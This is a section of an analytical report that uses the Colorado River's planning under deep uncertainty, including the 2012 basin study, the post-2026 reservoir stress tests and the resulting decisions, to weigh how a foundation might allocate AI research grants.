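Water agencies have used these methods on real rivers and budgets since the 2000s, and their experience is probably the best guide to what a foundation could expect. It bears on three separate questions:

1. Did the methods change what people decided?
2. Did the decisions turn out better than they otherwise would have?
3. Would another method have led to the same choice?

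Success stories usually provide evidence on only the first question. The Inland Empire agency sped up its water recycling after RAND's analysis, so the analysis probably had some influence. But the drop in failures was simulated, so it doesn't show whether the agency's customers got cheaper or more reliable water. The Colorado River offers evidence on all three questions, because planners there have used the methods for more than a decade and published most of their results.

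### The 2012 study of the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. One acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters, enough to supply two to four homes for a year.

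The river carries less than that. Its natural flow is the amount that would pass if nobody upstream used or stored any water. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), this averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. In dry years, two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead downstream of it, make up the difference as long as they have water to spare.

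In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began a study of how the river could meet demand over the next 50 years. The agency had RAND try out Robust Decision Making on the problem, then adopted it for the study. Analysts combined a large set of possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which made 23,508 futures. They then simulated the river's dams and users month by month to 2060 in each future.

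One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Scenario discovery showed that existing management was likely to miss it if two things happened together:

- the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year;
- at least one eight-year drought had an average flow below 13 million.

The analysts named this combination "Low Historical Supply" because such conditions had already occurred on the river. The Upper Basin's goal of passing enough water downstream was at risk mainly from flows that appeared only in climate projections.

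The participants then assembled four packages of remedies. One emphasized reliability and another the environment. A third combined those two, and the last included only the measures they shared. In the simulation, a manager added the next measure in the package whenever the reservoir levels or the previous five years of flow fell below a trigger. In futures with declining flow, the reliability package and the combined one did most to keep Lake Mead from falling too low, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package did less well but cost no more than about $5.25 billion a year.

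Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years*, list conservation in cities and on farms and groundwater desalination among the options that consistently helped. As with the energy research portfolios, the states could start on these while they argued about the rest, and the region later developed some of the low-regret measures.

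Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later calculated that if the chance of a severe decline in flow is about 30 percent, the measures in the study will probably not be enough, and the region will need bigger changes such as water markets and new prices.

The study most clearly affected the agency's own methods. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) traces the agency's work on deep uncertainty back to the study and argues for continuing it. But the basic rules for sharing water between Lake Powell and Lake Mead, which dated from 2007, remained in force with several additions until 2026.

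### Testing new rules for the reservoirs

Before those rules expired, the agency had to compare possible replacements. In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), its final statement on the environmental impact of the plans, the Bureau of Reclamation explains why it chose stress tests. Its investments since 2004 in predicting the river's flow had brought only limited improvement. The agency also concluded that probability-based projections in earlier planning had failed to convey the real risks and had contributed to weak protection against the drought.

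The agency tested each plan against 400 sequences of future flow. The first 200 came from the river's record since 1988, climate models, and a statistical model in which the river keeps drying while its flow becomes more variable. An algorithm then chose 200 more to fill gaps in that set. It compared sequences on 13 statistics, such as the average flow in the driest ten years, and repeatedly picked the candidate least like any already on the list. Fifty of the additions drew on a reconstruction of a severe drought between 1576 and 1600.

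A foundation could copy this step without a computer. After its advisers list the obvious futures, they could ask which plausible combination is least like anything on the list. In the three-project example, they might have thought of a race with hidden faults much sooner by asking this.

The agency also excluded 996 of 5,600 candidate sequences because it doubted their very high flows. That may have been sensible, but removing wet futures tends to make every plan look worse, as in the Inland Empire study.

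The main measure of robustness was the share of futures in which a plan met a goal. For Lake Powell, the goal was to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that engineers are reluctant to rely on for long. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2026 document on decision making under deep uncertainty, *DMDU Overview and Approach*, describes how analysts then looked for the flows that cause failure. They applied PRIM, the usual algorithm for scenario discovery, to only one flow statistic at a time so that each result would be a single number anyone could understand.

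These are the results for the main plans. The cuts are the largest that each plan would make in a year to deliveries from Lake Mead, including assumed cuts to Mexico. Both cuts and flows are in millions of acre-feet:

| Plan | Largest cut | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Lake Mead stays above 975 feet | Ten-year average flow at which Lake Powell is likely to fall too low |
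|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 or less |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 or less |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 or less |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 or less |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 or less |
| Maximum Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 or less |

The last column is the most useful because people can compare it with the river's history. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, had an average flow of 11.8 million acre-feet, and the agency estimates that the ten years ending in 2026 will average about 11.5 million. If the river's flow stays near these recent levels, Lake Powell is likely to fall too low under Basic Coordination or Supply Driven. Under the bottom three plans, that would be likely only in a decade drier than any on record.

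That protection requires large cuts in water deliveries. The Lower Basin and Mexico are together entitled to 9 million acre-feet a year, so a cut of 4 million would take 44 percent of their water. In the driest futures, with average flows below 10 million acre-feet, even the three most protective plans would leave Lake Mead below 975 feet between 49 and 59 percent of the time. The agency warns that "even large and unprecedented reductions" might not stabilize the reservoirs then.

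Planners who considered only one expected flow would not have found that limit. A foundation might likewise find a group of futures in which no division of its money among the available projects does much good. It should then look for other projects rather than keep adjusting the shares.

### What the analysis contributed to the decision

The seven states never agreed on a plan, even after the Secretary of the Interior brought their governors together several times. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), issued in August, therefore sets only broad limits for the next ten years, such as a maximum cut to the Lower Basin states of 3 million acre-feet a year. The department will issue detailed rules within those limits, normally for two years at a time.

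The first set of rules cuts deliveries by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Eos (2026), a science magazine, reports that Arizona loses 760,000 of this, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. The Upper Basin states lose nothing.

The methods had their clearest influence on which plans the agency considered. In 2023 the agency opened a website where anyone could design rules for the reservoirs and test them in thousands of possible futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. These figures show that people used the site, but not that it improved anyone's judgment. The Bureau of Reclamation credits the site with a major role in shaping Maximum Flexibility, which grew out of a proposal by conservation groups. The site also helped three federal agencies agree on the goals behind part of Enhanced Coordination.

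The department adopted neither of those plans but the one in the table's "Preferred" row, which protects Lake Powell in fewer futures but places a smaller burden on water users in most dry conditions. The agency called this an appropriate balance. The stress tests showed the tradeoff between protecting the reservoir and supplying water users, but the department still had to judge how much a city's or a farmer's water is worth compared with a safer reservoir.

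The agency also had to invent representative operating rules to test the framework, which doesn't contain detailed ones. The Department of the Interior stresses that these assumptions don't commit it to anything, so the 58 percent figure is a result for rules that nobody has adopted. The test divided the 1.25 million acre-feet based on proposals by the Lower Basin states. The number that matters most for the next two years therefore came more from bargaining than from the analysis of the 400 futures.

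The stress tests probably had more effect on the upper limit. A cut of 3 million acre-feet is more than twice what the states had offered, and would be hard to justify without looking at futures drier than the historical record. The framework also resembles an adaptive plan, since it replaces a single set of rules lasting about 20 years with a series of shorter-term ones. Its triggers are weaker than those of the Thames plan, though, because they only require the agency to consult the parties about further action if forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000. The parties would then have to agree on that action during an emergency, after failing to do so beforehand.

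Those who lost out under the rules objected quickly, and Nevada sued on August 24. *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior* (Galang, 2026), a statement from the governor's office, says southern Nevada could lose more than 70 percent of its share. In Arizona, Know Your Water News' *Record of Decision and Operating Guidelines underscore need for 3-state deal* welcomed the rules for the first two years but called the framework for later years unlawful. Both complaints are about who should go without water, which a simulation can't decide, and neither depends on how much the river will carry.

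### What happened to the reservoirs

The Colorado's reservoirs hold much less water than when planners began using these methods. Lake Mead and Lake Powell both reached record lows in August 2026. Lake Powell stood at 3,520 feet, only 20 feet above the level that the stress tests were designed to protect. Together the two reservoirs held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

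This doesn't show that the 2012 study failed. It warned of low average flows combined with a long drought, and the river then had its driest ten years on record. But the warning partly described conditions that had already occurred, and its accuracy didn't give anyone the power to change the rules. The states agreed on extra conservation in 2014, 2019 and 2024, which presumably slowed the decline. Nobody can say how much of that conservation they would have agreed to without the study.

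The second question therefore remains unanswered for the Colorado and the other cases. A fair test would need many similar decisions, some made with these methods and some without, and years of results from each.

The first question is easier for a foundation to investigate, if it prepares. Before starting the analysis, the staff could choose a portfolio in their usual way, put it in a sealed file, and later compare it with the portfolio the analysis supports. If the two are nearly the same, the foundation spent a lot to confirm a choice it would have made anyway. If they differ, the staff can record why, and a reviewer can check a few years later whether those reasons held up.

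Outside experts had mixed opinions of the new framework. Douglas Kenney, who directs a western water policy program at the University of Colorado, told Eos that it was "well reasoned" but might not work in practice. He thinks a true solution probably requires permanently taking a lot of farmland out of production, which is beyond a water agency's job. Any analysis that lists only the actions its sponsor can take has the same weakness. For example, a foundation can fund an auditing tool but can't require companies to act on the results, so even the best portfolio on its list may be far from adequate.

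### Whether another method would have chosen the same plan

The Colorado figures allow a rough comparison with ordinary forecasting. Suppose a planner assumes a single average flow for the next ten years and accepts any plan that should keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet at that flow:

| Assumed flow (millions of acre-feet a year) | Plans that pass |
|---|---|
| 14.6 (average from 1906 to 2024) | All except No Action |
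| 12.1 (average from 2016 to 2025) | Basic Coordination, Preferred, Enhanced Coordination, Maximum Flexibility |
| 10.9 (a tenth less than the recent average) | Preferred, Enhanced Coordination, Maximum Flexibility |

A planner who trusted the long-term average would have accepted almost any plan. One who used the average of the most recent ten years would have accepted Basic Coordination, which fails if the flow is only 0.2 million acre-feet lower. But a cautious planner who reduced that recent average by a tenth would have chosen the same three plans as someone seeking protection against a record drought.

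Stress-testing was therefore a big improvement on a careless forecast, but a careful forecast with a safety margin might have done nearly as well. A single average also hides the order of wet and dry years, which can greatly affect a reservoir. The advantage of the stress test was that nobody had to agree on whether the right margin was 5 percent or 20 percent. A foundation whose advisers already agree on a pessimistic estimate of spillover may gain little from testing hundreds of other estimates.

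The choice also depends on how planners measure robustness. Maximum Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 94 percent of futures, compared with 81 percent for Enhanced Coordination. But when the Bureau of Reclamation ranked the plans by Lake Powell's median level in the driest futures, Enhanced Coordination came first and Maximum Flexibility second. The median shows how high the lake stays in a typical bad year, but not how often it falls below 3,500 feet.

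The ranking of Basic Coordination and Supply Driven also depends on the measure. Supply Driven meets the Lake Powell goal in 35 percent of futures, compared with 19 percent for Basic Coordination, but it becomes vulnerable at a higher flow. Those two results cover slightly different periods, 13 years and 10, so the comparison isn't exact.

The comparisons of water plans in North Carolina and Sussex found similar differences between the methods' recommendations, though two methods gave much the same advice on climate policy. In the foundation's own example, the training method (A) gets the whole budget if the advisers use average payoff, about half if they use minimax regret, and nothing if they use maximin.

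The Bureau of Reclamation chose to count the futures that meet a goal because experts on fish, power or recreation could each set a goal that made sense in their field, and because the same goals could be used to search for vulnerable conditions. These are good reasons, but they don't make the resulting ranking more correct than one based on another measure. The agency had some protection against relying on one number because it ran more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects. A foundation can get similar protection with little extra work by scoring its final two or three portfolios with several measures. The choice of measure matters only if the winner changes, in which case the advisers should discuss which kind of failure they most want to avoid.

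### What reviews of practice have found

The Colorado is unusually well documented, so it may not be typical. In *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021) reviewed 37 case studies of Robust Decision Making, adaptive pathways, info-gap and two related methods. They selected these from 2,053 documents, including duplicates, which they found by searching for work on water, energy, transport, telecommunications and waste.

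They found the methods effective at producing plans for many kinds of deep uncertainty. Some plans also accounted for institutions, such as laws and the division of responsibilities between agencies. But the studies largely ignored the organizations and individuals who would make the decisions. An organization is unlikely to adopt a method that clashes with its usual procedures, or to carry out a plan that conflicts with its objectives. Individuals have limited time and fall back on habit, emotion and sources they already trust.

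Published case studies probably also make the methods look more successful than they are, because analysts have little reason to write up a project that the client abandoned halfway. The evidence that the methods produce good plans is therefore weaker than the evidence that the plans neglect the people who must use them.

Bonjean Stanton and Roelich recommend studying the setting before choosing a method. A foundation could first ask who has the authority to stop a grant, how stopping one affects the program officer's career, and whether the board reads documents longer than two pages. If the board approves projects one at a time, a method that compares whole portfolios will have no effect until the board changes its procedure.

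Uptake is still slow. For *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) surveyed a mailing list of more than 1,400 researchers and practitioners. The survey returned only 33 entries, so even with the team's own suggestions added, the catalog surely misses some tools. It lists 16 software tools and 28 guides, games and other resources. Most of the resources introduce the ideas, and few give technical instructions for a particular method. They also lean toward water, so a foundation that wants to apply these methods to research grants should expect to adapt material written for other purposes.

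Schlumberger and colleagues partly blame the slow uptake on the lack of such a catalog. The effort required may be a bigger obstacle. For the Colorado, the agency gave six training webinars and held three to six meetings with experts on each of the 17 subjects, and nearly 200 people helped prepare the final impact statement. A foundation with $10 million to give away could not justify that much work. It could pay for a small model and a few days of its advisers' time, which is closer to the scale of the three-project example.

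Some users use these methods again, which is modest evidence that they find them worthwhile. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a utility that has stress-tested its long-term plans since 2010. The utility later paid for a Robust Decision Making study of its 2015 plan, and RAND used that study to propose what the utility should monitor.

Another gap concerns side effects, a funder's main worry. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically checked whether the methods suit problems in which several uncertain conditions interact and remedies have unintended consequences. It proposes two criteria for such problems and uses them to test a range of methods on a simplified case. This can help a planner find out which methods can represent a side effect at all, but a simplified case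 can't show whether people make better decisions with those methods.

### What carries over to research funding

Water planners have two advantages over a foundation. The first is that their models use measurable physical quantities. If they simulate releasing a million acre-feet from Lake Powell, engineers can calculate roughly how far the lake will drop and compare the result with past years. A foundation has to estimate how a published training method would change the plans of several secretive companies.

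Water planners' second advantage is a long record. A result such as "this plan fails if the ten-year average flow is 11.9 million acre-feet or less" is useful because they can check it against flow records that go back to 1906. If the foundation finds that its portfolio does harm when spillover exceeds 30 percent, its advisers can still use that threshold to identify what they disagree about. But they can't look up how often projects have crossed it, because the foundation has no comparable list of past projects and their spillover. A few well-studied cases, such as human feedback, could start that list.

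Thresholds are also easier to choose for a dam, because some are set by its physical design. Glen Canyon Dam stops generating electricity when its reservoir falls below an elevation of 3,490 feet. The foundation has to decide for itself how much added risk is too much, and it has no instrument to measure when it has reached that level.

The most important difference is that AI developers react to what funders pay for, while a river doesn't react to a water plan. Every plan in the Colorado analysis faced the same 400 sequences of flow, which made a fair comparison easy. Suppose the foundation tests the training method (A) in 400 futures, 100 of which have a race between developers, and the method does harm in a race and succeeds otherwise. Its success rate is 75 percent. But if publishing the method would itself start a race in a third of the other 300 futures, the method does harm in 200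 futures and its success rate falls to 50 percent.

The foundation can correct for this by replacing whether a race occurs, in its list of uncertainties, with how readily companies would start racing when a useful method appears. The model would then calculate whether a race begins under each portfolio, and different portfolios would lead to different numbers of races even with the same starting assumptions.

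Human reactions also matter on the Colorado. The table gives two figures for Lake Mead under Supply Driven, 69 and 81 percent. Both versions have the same maximum cut and differ only in how they divide cuts among water users. The Bureau of Reclamation attributes the gap to how this division interacts with its assumptions about users storing the water they save. If such an assumption can move a result by 12 percentage points in a model dominated by rainfall and snow, it could easily determine the result in a model that consists mostly of human behavior.

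Climate economics offers a closer parallel. In 2016 Edmundo Molina-Perez tested seven international policies, made up of carbon taxes and subsidies for technology and research, against 12 climate scenarios and 300 combinations of assumptions about technology. Companies in the model respond to policy, directing their research toward fossil or clean energy depending on prices, market size and how advanced each technology already is. Companies in poorer countries copy and adapt what others have invented. Uncertainty about technology affected the results as much as uncertainty about the climate, and no single policy did well in every future.

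This was an academic exercise, so it isn't evidence that the method improves real policy, but it does show that analysts can include private researchers' responses in a stress test. A foundation could use the same structure to model how AI companies shift effort between safety and capabilities as new methods change the value of each to them. But it would lack the long records available for energy, so it would have to treat the strength of those responses as one of its largest uncertainties.

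The foundation's task is easier in one respect than that of the Colorado River's planners, most of whose difficulties came from needing seven states to agree. The foundation can adopt a portfolio without the agreement of those who stand to lose from it, although another funder may still pay for a project it rejects.
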